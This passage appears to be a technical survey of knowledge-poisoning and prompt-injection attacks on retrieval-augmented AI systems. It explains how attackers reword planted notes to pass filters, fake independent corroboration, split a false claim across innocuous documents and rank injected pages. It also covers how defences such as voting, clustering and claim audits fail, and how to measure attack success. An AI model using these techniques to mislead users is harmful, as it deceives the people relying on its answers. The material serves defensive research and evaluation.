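CAMOUFLAGE checked each rewording with two similarity scores and a language model that judged whether the main assertion had changed. It set the similarity thresholds using 200 pairs of claims that three people had labelled, and the combined checks accepted no pair that the people had rejected. But the successful rewordings contained more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". "The Ostrel Bridge reportedly opened in 1931" is a weaker claim than the original, and a fact-checker could reasonably accept it if some source reports that date. Some of CAMOUFLAGE's successes may therefore come from changing the claim.

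In TREPAT, the versions that changed more labels also preserved less meaning. For propaganda sentences, whole rewordings changed 56.3% of the labels and had an average similarity score of 0.54 out of 1, while selected edits changed 38.7% and scored 0.71. Where two linguists had a preference, they judged that TREPAT's selected edits preserved meaning better than the best competing method in 64% to 75% of cases. This comparison doesn't measure how often TREPAT kept the meaning intact. Zhang and colleagues' *Adversarial Decoding* cites a 2020 study by Morris and others in which the success rate of earlier attacks fell by more than 70% once the rewritten text had to be grammatical and keep its meaning.

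Testing the whole bridge system partly guards against counting reworded notes that have lost the false claim, because the attack succeeds only if the system answers 1931. A note reworded to say that the bridge was open by 1935 may pass every filter, but it gives the generator no basis for answering 1931. A test that only counts the notes that pass the filter lacks this safeguard, so the tester has to check separately that each note still makes the false claim.

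## Rewording one claim so that it looks like several sources

An attacker can make three planted notes about the Ostrel Bridge look independent by writing one text that gives the year as 1931, having a language model reword it twice, and publishing the three versions on what appear to be a local history blog, a tram enthusiasts' site and a travel guide. Paraphrase laundering of this kind produces false corroboration, because the pages seem to confirm one another but all come from the same text.

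Agreement counts as evidence because people who work separately rarely make the same mistake. Suppose a writer gets an opening date wrong one time in ten, and the wrong dates are spread evenly over ten years. The chance that one writer gives 1931 by mistake is then 1%. Three writers working separately would all make that mistake once in a million cases, but three who copied the same page would make it once in a hundred. In both cases the generator receives three passages that agree.

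### How repetition overturned a preference for official sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 models with downloadable weights, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, choose between conflicting sources. In each test, they gave a model two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one value, such as a date, and the model had to pick one. All 7,440 pairs of tables were fictional, for the same reason that the Ostrel Bridge is.

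The model first saw the tables with no source, then with an invented source for each: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. If $C$ is the version without sources and $C'$ the version with them, the preference for the source of table A is

$$\text{SP}=P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C)$$

A model that chose A with 50% probability before and 62% afterwards has a preference of 12 points. Every pair appeared in both orders.

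All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one with none. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An attacker can invent any of these labels. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a claimed source changes how much weight evidence receives, even when nothing authenticates the source.

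Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, the least trusted source, and repeated the social media claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two separate tables, from two users | 33.90 |
| One merged table, naming both users | 6.17 |
| Two separate tables, both from the same user | 30.04 |

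Every model switched to the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, even if one user had posted it twice, but stayed with the government's claim when the tables were merged into one. Adding a second user's name moved the models toward the social media claim by roughly 4 to 6 points, and adding a second copy of the table moved them by roughly 28 to 30. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the claim appeared and only slightly to how many people made it.

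Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better: Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with or without a repeated table, and also prompted it to consider credibility. In the comparison between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. They have not tested this on ordinary web pages, where repeated claims are harder to recognize.

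The repeated tables were identical, so a simple duplicate filter would have removed the extra copy. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) interprets the result as a sign that models' answers depend on token counts rather than independent confirmations. If that were the whole explanation, rewording a claim might weaken the effect, because the copies would share fewer words.

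### Whether reworded copies work as well

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested reworded copies on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models first answered from memory, then read up to ten documents that all opposed their answer. In one condition these were distinct web documents, and in the other they were rewordings of a single document.

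With all four models, the rewordings changed the answer more often than the distinct documents did, in 70% to 77% of cases compared with 63% to 68%. But when a model did change its answer, it took more rewordings on average (1.7 to 2.2) than distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5). With Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents worked better when there were only one or two, and the rewordings overtook them as more were added. An attacker who can fill only two or three slots may therefore do better to write separate arguments for 1931.

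The advantage also shrank when the model already had evidence on both sides, as it would in the bridge system. After reading one document for each answer, models changed their answers less often, and Llama 3.1 70B gave additional rewordings less weight than additional distinct documents. Some smaller models still gave rewordings more weight. Part of the original gap may come from style, since a GPT model wrote the rewordings while the distinct documents were paragraphs cut from web pages.

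Naphade left out publishers' names, while Schuster and colleagues varied the names but kept the text identical. Neither experiment combined three rewordings with three apparent publishers, as the attacker in the bridge case would. Together, the results make it likely that this attack would work, but they don't provide a success rate for it.

### Five documents that each reveal little

Three rewordings of "opened in 1931" all state the same false date, so a reviewer who checks any one of them against the archive will find the error. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) instead divides a false claim among five documents so that most would look harmless alone. Each document is a neutral paragraph of about 120 words, only 19 to 29 of which support the false answer, and none of the documents mentions the correct answer.

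Each of the five documents supports the false answer in a different way. The first stresses details that make it plausible, and the second connects the question to ideas associated with it. The third blurs the difference between the true and false answers. The fourth treats the false answer as common knowledge, and the fifth states it briefly. For the Ostrel Bridge, one note might describe the city's building projects of the early 1930s, while another might mention in passing a shop that opened "the same year as the bridge, 1931".

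Pereira and colleagues ran the attack in 108 settings, which covered every combination of two benchmarks, three retrievers, two generators, three values of $k$ (2, 3 and 5) and three arrangements of databases. A regression then estimated how much each choice changed the attack success rate:

| Change to the system or the attack | Effect on success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Poisoning both databases instead of one | +11.0 |
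| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| Retrieving five passages instead of two | +7.6 |
| Using a graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −6.4 |
| Adding a second database | −8.4 |

Adding a clean database helped the defender, but if the attacker poisoned that one too, the attacker gained a net 2.6 points. The second database was a copy of the first, so the protection presumably came from retrieving the same clean passages again. This suggests that repeating passages can help the correct answer as well as the false one, even without independent sources.

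Pereira and colleagues conclude that weak signals add up across the retrieved passages. The effect of $k$ fits this explanation, but retrieving more passages also raises the chance of retrieving the one document that states the claim outright. Planting that document alone and comparing the success rates would separate the two explanations.

They also scored how openly each document pushed the false answer, and most of the text was rated normal, unlike text from a direct attack. However, the score depends mostly on whether a document states the false answer, so documents written to avoid stating it were bound to score low. A detector that works differently might still find them.

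### Voting, and what it takes for granted

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which applies the passage-by-passage vote described earlier or has the model answer from small groups of passages. Because answers vary in wording, one version extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. A keyword counts once per answer, so a passage that repeats "1931" twenty times still has one vote.

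In a simple vote among $k$ passages, an attacker who controls $k'$ of them cannot change the result if

$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the remaining honest passages. The table applies this to the five passages about the Ostrel Bridge. In the last column, only the two highest-ranked genuine pages give the opening year, and any others abstain.

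| Planted passages | Every genuine passage gives 1927 | Only two genuine passages give 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1927 wins 4–1 | 1927 wins 2–1 |
| Two | 1927 wins 3–2 | 2–2 tie |
| Three | 1931 wins 3–2 | 1931 wins 3–2 |

The last column may be more realistic, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that most of the questions they sampled had fewer than three relevant passages. Grouping passages improves each answer but leaves fewer votes. Five passages in groups of up to two make three groups, so two planted notes in different groups could control the majority.

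RobustRAG explicitly assumes that useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that without such a majority, even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone. The system's vote counts passages regardless of their origin. Rewording a planted passage helps an attacker get extra versions past a near-duplicate filter, and each version that gets through counts as another vote.

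On RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly with no attack. For 38% of questions, it could guarantee a correct answer whatever the attacker wrote. The main tests allowed one planted passage in ten, so this guarantee does not cover an attacker who plants three passages out of five.

### Clustering, which treats agreement as suspicious

*TrustRAG* (2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that planted texts made by the same process resemble one another more than genuine pages do. It sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and looks for an unusually tight one. Three light rewordings of one note should form such a cluster. A single planted note has nothing to cluster with, and the CamoDocs attack spread out its documents' embeddings to avoid this test.

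Genuine pages about one fact can also resemble one another. If four pages say in similar words that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1927, they may form the tightest cluster themselves or be grouped with the planted notes. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a related defence and includes a case where five planted and four genuine documents ended up in the same cluster. The defence removed all nine, leaving the generator with one irrelevant document. An earlier check for near-duplicates had removed nothing, because no two documents were similar enough.

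Jung and colleagues found that TrustRAG lost many honest articles on invented news events at other thresholds as well as its default. In a separate comparison on five benchmarks, *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that TrustRAG refused more questions when there was no attack than when there was one, averaging 27% and 12% respectively.

### Auditing claims across sources

Cordon-MAS, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, keeps retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. One model call extracts short factual claims from the passages. A second audits the claims, a third decides whether the surviving ones are enough to answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer from those alone. The audit gives each claim $c$ a risk score

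$$R(c)=I(c)\,\big(1-S(c)\big)$$

Here $I$ measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed, and $S$ is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The system rejects claims that score above 0.65, certifies those that score 0.45 or below, and leaves out the rest.

Suppose all five bridge passages give a date and each claim has an influence of 0.9. A lone planted note has no support, so it scores 0.9 and the audit rejects it. With two planted notes, one of the four other passages supports each note, so each scores 0.675, which is still too high. With three, support rises to one half and the score falls to 0.45, so the audit certifies their date, 1931. The two genuine claims now score 0.675, and the audit rejects them.

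The published rule for agreement accepts different verbs only within five groups of synonyms, none of which covers opening a bridge. If the system applied the rule strictly, "opened in 1931" and "was inaugurated in 1931" would not support each other, which would hurt the attacker. Two honest pages that used different verbs for 1927 would not support each other either.

In the standard test, Cordon-MAS cut the average attack success rate from 27.5% for an undefended system to 2.1%, while TrustRAG cut it to 26.0% and RobustRAG to 14.3%. When there was no attack, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions, but its answers were more often correct than the undefended system's. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, against about 53% for the undefended system.

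Yu and colleagues then attacked their own defence with documents that confirmed one another's false claims. The audit let through 70.3% of these claims, and in 63.3% of cases they also passed the later check. An appendix puts the success rate at only 8% to 10%, but it estimates those figures by scaling other results. The discussion of limitations reports a rate of 46.9% on a set of scientific claims, which fell to 26.5% when the auditor also checked claims against what the model had learned in training. That extra check could not help with claims about a fictional bridge, which the model could not have learned about in training. Yu and colleagues conclude that a system facing several colluding sources needs evidence from outside the retrieved documents.

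### A network that sells agreement

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a commercial operation that publishes coordinated articles for AI assistants to find. They paid a vendor to promote a fictitious company, then found more accounts by looking up the other brands that the publishing accounts had promoted. On three Chinese platforms, they found 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that they infer to be paid promotion. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers, so the articles were very unlikely to have been meant for subscribers.

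For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles under 716 different titles. Many of the articles ranked the brand as the "king" of a traditional group of manufacturers. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road bikes, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. In one run, it cited two pages as separate references, although they shared a passage of 2,630 characters and were largely the same text.

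In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested nine assistants from China and the United States with questions that buyers might ask. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that names the relevant client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. For Wenxin, the two figures were 18% and 38%. In another set of questions, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named the leading brand in the category.

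Among 14 clients, the number of articles published in the previous year had no significant relationship with how often the assistants named a client's brand, and a separate test of 40 clients found the same. The study also cannot show how often the assistants would have named these brands without the articles. It establishes that coordinated pages reach AI answers, but the benefit to a client remains uncertain.

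### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages, often under names that make them look like separate local outlets. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. NewsGuard warned that the network was publishing in bulk to influence AI systems, a practice often called "LLM grooming".

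Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attributed those references to data voids, which are topics with so few reliable pages that a poor source appears by default.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard based its prompts on claims the network was known to have spread, and in some prompts it treated the claim as true or asked for text promoting it. Its figure is therefore a better measure of how chatbots handle difficult requests than of what an ordinary user would see.

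The two explanations also call for different defences. If a data void is the cause, a single page could produce the false answers, so collapsing 150 copies into one would change little, and publishing reliable pages on the topic would help more. If the number of copies matters, treating them as one source should make the false answers less common. Testing which explanation is right would require running the same questions on a stored copy of the search results, first with all the network's pages, then with one, then with none.

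### What would show that sources are independent

A system could group passages by origin and give each group one vote. If it recognized the three planted notes as one source, the bridge vote would be two to one for 1927. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) examines a method that groups records in this way before the model answers. The effect of splitting or merging groups varied between models, so an operator would have to test the generator in use. The method also relies on labels for which records depend on one another, and producing those labels is the main difficulty.

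Grouping need not be all or nothing. A standard formula in statistics converts $n$ sources whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Three copies of one text have a correlation $\rho$ of 1 and count as one source. Two genuine pages with a correlation of 0.2 count as 1.67 sources, so 1927 has more support. But if the system wrongly assigns the three planted notes a correlation of 0.2, they count as 2.14 sources and 1931 has more support. The attacker rewords the notes and varies the publishers to make the system underestimate $\rho$.

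Provenance, the record of who published a text, when, and where it came from, is one way to estimate how independent sources are. In the Chinese network, titles changed after a television exposé in March 2026, but timing still revealed the links between accounts, which typically copied an article to another platform within about half an hour. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence.

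Collecting this information takes a lot of work. The researchers had to search the platforms for hundreds of brand names and download the histories of about 2,000 accounts. In a check on Bilibili, about one in 13 of the accounts they had assigned to the network did not belong to it, so a filter built on such labels would penalize some innocent publishers. An attacker with three notes could also register three unrelated sites and publish the notes a week apart.

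Shared errors are easier to look for, since they require only the text. If the name of the bridge's engineer is misspelled in the same odd way on two pages, one was probably copied from the other or both were based on the same source. However, a language model can easily correct the spelling when it rewords the note. Mistakes also get copied between legitimate pages, so a shared error is evidence of a common origin but doesn't show which pages an attacker planted.

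The same difficulty affects any system that counts origins. Both genuine pages about the Ostrel Bridge may have taken their date from the city archive. They would then also count as one source, and the vote would be tied at one each. A newspaper report from 1927 would break the tie, because its writer could not have copied from a later history. But someone would first have to digitize the newspaper and add it to the corpus.

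## Counting attack success

Researchers report a success rate for most of the attacks described so far, but they do not all count the same thing. Some count planted pages that ranked, some count planted pages the answer cited, and others count false claims the answer repeated. A tester should choose which of these to count before running the test.

To measure a useful success rate, the tester needs many questions, for example 200 about different fictional bridges, stations and town halls, each with its own planted notes. Asking a single question about the Ostrel Bridge 200 times would show how much the generator's answers vary from run to run, but not how well the attack works on other questions.

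### Exposure, citation and adoption

For each question, the tester records whether the system was exposed to the planted text, whether the answer cites that text, and whether the answer adopts its claim. As with knowledge poisoning, the attack success rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the adoption rate among exposed cases, provided the system never adopts the claim without exposure.

Citing the planted note is a separate outcome from repeating its false date, because an answer can give the date as 1931 without citing the note, or cite the note and reject the date. In the WARP tests, Co-STORM often cited the altered page without naming the invented entity.

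For attacks with more stages, the overall success rate is the product of more rates. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that plant a false memory in an AI agent. It multiplies the share of cases where the agent stores the memory, the share of stored memories it later retrieves, and the share of retrieved memories it uses. If each rate were 80%, the attack would succeed 51% of the time. Each rate must be measured in the same setting, on cases that passed the previous stage. One of the paper's products is only approximate because its last rate comes from a different retrieval setting.

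Planted content can reach a model far more often than the attack succeeds. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of injection attacks on software for AI agents. In 21.6% of runs, planted content reached the model but the attack failed completely. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs.

The event to count depends on the attack:

| Attack | Event to count | What else to check |
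|---|---|---|
| Knowledge poisoning | The answer states the false claim | Whether it also gives the correct one |
| Indirect prompt injection | The answer does what the instruction orders | How often the clean run does the same, for example by refusing |
| Citations added to a source | The answer states the source's claim | The result for the same source without the citations |
| Citations added to an answer | A citation does not support its sentence | Citation precision, and whether readers trust the answer more |
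| Rewording to pass a filter | The note passes and the answer states the claim | Whether the reworded note still makes the claim |
| Rewording to imitate several sources | The answer states the claim | The result with one copy |

### Sixty adoptions in 200 questions

Suppose planted text reaches the context for 160 of the 200 questions, and the system gives the attacker's answer for 60 of those. Exposure is 80%, adoption given exposure is 37.5%, and the attack success rate is 30%.

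A different set of 200 questions would give a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval shows which true rates are reasonably consistent with the count:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of questions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 60 successful attacks on 200 questions, the interval is 24% to 37%.

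The tester then asks the same questions with nothing planted. Suppose the system gives the attacker's answer to four of them, by guessing or by misreading a genuine page. The clean rate is 2%, so the attack raised the rate by 28 percentage points. The uncertainty in this increase depends on how many of the four questions are also among the 60. The 95% interval is about 22 to 34 points if all four are, and 21 to 35 if none are, so the tester should keep the results for each question and not just the totals.

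The clean rate can be large enough to change a comparison. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, with one planted passage per question. Llama 3 8B's answers contained the attacker's answer for 60 questions from HotpotQA and 64 from Natural Questions. In the clean run, this happened for 17 questions from HotpotQA and 2 from Natural Questions. The raw rates under attack are almost equal, but subtracting the clean rates leaves 43 points on HotpotQA and 62 on Natural Questions.

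The excess is a net figure. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 46 responses that had not contained it in the clean run, and was missing from three that had. When Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passages and asked the questions again, the answer disappeared from 45 of the 46, which is good evidence that the planted text had caused it to appear.

### SearchInject, and a fall in exposure alone

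Some defences try to keep planted pages out of the context. In *SearchInject* (2026), Zhou, Jing and colleagues tested one such filter on 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries. For each query, they built four kinds of page, each containing an injected instruction and using a different method to rank well:

- **Title stuffing:** the page repeats the query's main terms in its title and first sentence.
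- **Doorway:** the page opens with a summary written for the query, then gives the instruction.
- **Near duplicate:** the page copies most of a relevant abstract and adds the instruction at the end.
- **Hidden metadata:** the page puts the query's terms in fields that the search engine indexes, while its visible text looks more natural.

The filter scores each page on its relevance to the query $r$, signs of search manipulation $a$, and the likelihood that it contains an instruction $i$:

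$$s=\sigma(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4\,ar+\beta_5\,ir)$$

The last two terms let the warning signs carry a different weight on highly relevant pages. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter withholds the page and the next page in the ranking takes its place. Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold on separate data so that the filter would withhold at most 0.5% of honest pages.

With BM25 as the retriever, planted pages reached the top ten at these rates:

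| Page type | Exposure without the filter | Exposure with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Title stuffing | 100% | 8.3% |
| Doorway | 100% | 23.0% |
| Near duplicate | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Hidden metadata | 100% | 12.3% |
| All four | 94.1% | 15.8% |

Two other retrievers showed almost the same relative reduction, about 83% to 84%. The filter barely changed ranking quality when no pages were planted. It withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of honest pages in the test, slightly more than the limit. These results cover only familiar kinds of attack, because the filter's training data included all four page types and the researchers did not write pages to evade it.

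Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the filter also prevented hijacked answers. They took 104 cases in which the planted page reached the top five, and had two small models, Qwen3 4B and Phi-4 mini, judge whether the retrieved sources supported a scientific claim. The filter removed the planted page in 83 of them. But they confirmed no hijacks even with the filter off, with either model or either of two prompts. They acknowledge that the follow-up therefore could not show that the filter reduced attack success.

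The result also does not show that the attack was harmless. Four cases remained unresolved in every condition. If all four were hijacks, the rate without the filter would be 3.8%, with a Wilson upper limit of about 9.5%. The models were also weak, judging only 38% to 52% of claims correctly when no text was planted. Five answers that first looked like hijacks did not apply the cipher specified in the planted text. A stronger model might have followed more of the instructions, or recognized and ignored them.

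### Tests that skip the search

Many experiments put planted text directly into the model's context. These tests measure how often the model adopts the text once it is there. Reporting that rate as the attack success rate assumes that the search would always have returned the text.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, measured the difference for seven attacks on a shopping assistant. In their system, a search returns ten products, a reranker passes five to the generator, and the generator recommends three. Each attack edited the description of a product that ranked tenth in the clean run, so the generator had not seen it. In one test, the researchers put the edited description into the list of ten themselves. In the other, they rebuilt the index and ran the search. With BM25, four of the attacks gave these results:

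| Attack | Recommended, search skipped | Retrieved by the search | Reached the generator | Recommended, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override instruction | 41.0% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| TAP | 57.0% | 89.5% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| CORE-Review | 51.5% | 89.5% | 61.0% | 46.5% |
| CORE-Reason | 44.5% | 91.0% | 62.5% | 48.0% |

The last three attacks use a language model to revise the planted text repeatedly in response to the system's output. The other three, which use the model's parameters to choose tokens, succeeded at most 2.5% of the time in either test.

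The override instruction's success rate fell the most between the shortened test, which skips the search, and the full system. Its fixed wording diluted the product description, so the search often failed to return it. When the instruction reached the generator, it worked 77% of the time ($12.0/15.5$). CORE-Reason did slightly better in the full system than in the shortened test. Its text repeats the user's query, which helps it rank. Skipping the search can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

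### Searching the answer for a string

The simplest way to score an answer is to search it for the attacker's answer. If the attacker's answer is 1931, this method counts "One page gives 1931, but the city archive records 1927" as a success. Zou and colleagues found a real example in which GPT-4 replied that the attacker's answer would be correct in an alternate universe. Short answers cause another error. Zhang and colleagues, who built CorruptRAG, point out that "I do not know" contains "no", so when the attacker's answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", the search can count a refusal as a success.

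String matching can also miss successes, because an answer can express the attacker's claim in other words, such as "the early 1930s" for "1931". When Zhang and colleagues scored PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, string matching gave a success rate of 58%, a model judge 69% and people 73%. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reduces this problem by also searching for paraphrases of the attacker's answer, but that does not help to recognize answers that deny the claim.

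Responses that mention the attacker's answer only to deny it matter most when testing defences, because some defences make the model discuss conflicting evidence. In Dahal and Xiong's tests on HotpotQA, 60 of 100 responses contained the attacker's answer whether or not the TrustRAG defence was used, so by string matching TrustRAG appeared to have no effect. A model judge that checked whether responses endorsed the attacker's answer counted 35 successes without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

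Although the total stayed at 60 successes, 40 individual results changed. TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 successes and introduce 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the prevented successes but only six of the new ones. In the other 14 apparent new successes, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

Mistakes in saving the answers can also distort the count. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of each answer from a defence based on RobustRAG. After they recovered the full text, the number of HotpotQA answers containing the attacker's answer rose from 23 to 60.

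### Checking the model that does the judging

A language model can recognize a denial, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it correctly flags a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected reported rate is

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

With $t$ at 95% and $f$ at 5%, a true success rate of 2% is reported as 6.8%. False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work, because almost every answer then comes from a failed attack that the judge could wrongly count as a success.

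Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show why a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to make two systems comparable. In their example, an attack works half the time on each system, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. The reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

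Subtracting the clean run's rate removes part of the judge's error. If the judge has the same error rates in both runs, the reported excess is $t-f$ times the true excess, so a true excess of 28 points is reported as 25.2. But the error rates may differ, because planted text can produce more answers that mention 1931 only to reject it. The tester should therefore measure $t$ and $f$ separately on answers from the clean run, the attack and each defence.

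Dahal and Xiong checked their judge against human labels on 100 answers, including many they expected to be difficult. The labelers did not know which system had produced each answer. When the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it matched the human label in 64 of 69 cases. Its verdict was uncertain for another 26, so agreement falls to 64 of 95 if uncertain verdicts count as errors. A report should show how many verdicts were uncertain.

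The choice of evaluator can strongly affect the measured success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful content from a model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Which model had the higher rate also depended on the evaluator, while human labels gave the two models similar rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

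The success rate also depended on the cut-off. When a judge scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the criterion, checking the evaluator on a small labelled sample, and reporting its prompt, version and cut-off. Their own labels came from one person, so they are a reference point, not a definitive answer.

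Judging whether an answer gives 1931 is usually easier than judging whether it is harmful. Compliance with an instruction to favour one source tends to be harder to judge too, because the model may comply only partly. The two judges in the DeepSeek Harness assessment reported similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%).

### Choosing the criterion before reading the answers

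Suppose that, of 200 answers about the fictional buildings, 60 give only the attacker's date and another 20 give both dates without choosing between them. The success rate is 30% if the second group is excluded and 40% if it is counted. A tester who sets the counting rule after reading the answers can, even unintentionally, choose the one that supports the expected result. Whether ambiguous answers were counted also changed the success rates in De Stefano and colleagues' pipeline tests.

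Before scoring the answers, the tester should write a rule for what counts as a successful attack, with examples of difficult answers. The tester should then apply the rule without knowing which run produced each answer. If the rule doesn't cover some answers, the tester can report the success rate twice, counting those answers as successes and then as failures.

The two human reviewers planned for the SearchInject follow-up were unavailable. Zhou and colleagues finalized their automatic checks for a hijack after looking at preliminary labels, and they knew which condition each answer came from. They disclose this and call the follow-up exploratory.

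### Rewordings are not new questions

A tester can turn 20 questions into 200 by wording each one in ten ways. The variants help show whether the attack depends on guessing the user's phrasing, but the ten results for one question will tend to agree because they involve the same planted notes and genuine pages.

The formula for correlated sources also applies to each group of ten wordings. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 200 cases give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval around a success rate of 30% then widens from 24–37% to about 18–46%.

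Zhou and colleagues avoided this error in the main SearchInject experiment. Each retriever had 1,200 results, one for each of four page types on each of 300 queries. The researchers averaged the four results for each query and used 300 as the sample size. With BM25, they estimated that exposure fell by 78 points, with a deliberately cautious interval of 63 to 94.

Results for different questions can also depend on one another. In Dahal and Xiong's test, each group of ten questions shared planted passages. To estimate the uncertainty in a defence's effect, they repeatedly drew whole groups at random, so that related questions stayed together.

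### Repeated attempts and zero successes

An attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A success rate of 5% per attempt becomes 64% in 20 attempts. A success rate therefore needs to come with the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that did not match the number of attempts. One method generated 392 responses per prompt and kept the most promising, with a reported success rate of 89%. The other generated one response per prompt, with a reported success rate of 31%. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore does not show which method is better per attempt.

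Real attempts are rarely independent with equal chances of success. If an attack always works on 5% of questions and never works on the rest, its success rate is 5% after one attempt per question and still 5% after 20. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The difference suggests that some attacks kept failing however often the attacker tried.

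The same problem affects calculating a per-attempt rate from a success rate over several attempts. The earlier figure of about 0.6% per attempt against GPT-6 Astra, calculated from Gray Swan's estimate for 15 attempts, holds only if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. If some are much easier to attack than others, the average rate per attempt is higher.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes, it would have a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 failed attempts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 jailbreak responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Some of the responses came from an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. The 22% figure reflects the mix of attacks and models in the sample and would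 not apply to a RAG test, but a tester who allows many attempts should have a person check the apparent successes.

If an attack never succeeds in $n$ independent trials, the true rate can still be above zero. Setting the chance of seeing no successes to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Zero successes in 200 trials are consistent with a rate of up to about 1.5%, and zero in 40 with a rate of up to about 7.5%. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences against injection, gives 8.8% for 40 runs because it uses the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval. Both calculations assume independent trials, so 40 wordings of one question would justify a much weaker claim.

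### Accuracy, false rejections and refusals

A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. The tester therefore has to sort the answers into correct answers, the attacker's answer, other errors and refusals, both with and without planted text. The invented figures below extend the example of 200 questions to a defence that removes suspicious pages:

| Answer | Clean run | Attack | Clean run with defence | Attack with defence |
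|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 92 | 96 | 88 |
| Attacker's answer | 4 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| Other error | 16 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Refusal | 30 | 34 | 90 | 92 |

The defence cuts attack success from 30% to 4%, but it also lowers accuracy in the clean run from 75% to 48%. During an attack, the system gives slightly fewer correct answers with the defence than without it. An operator might still prefer a refusal to a false answer, but the attack success rate alone does not show the drop in accuracy.

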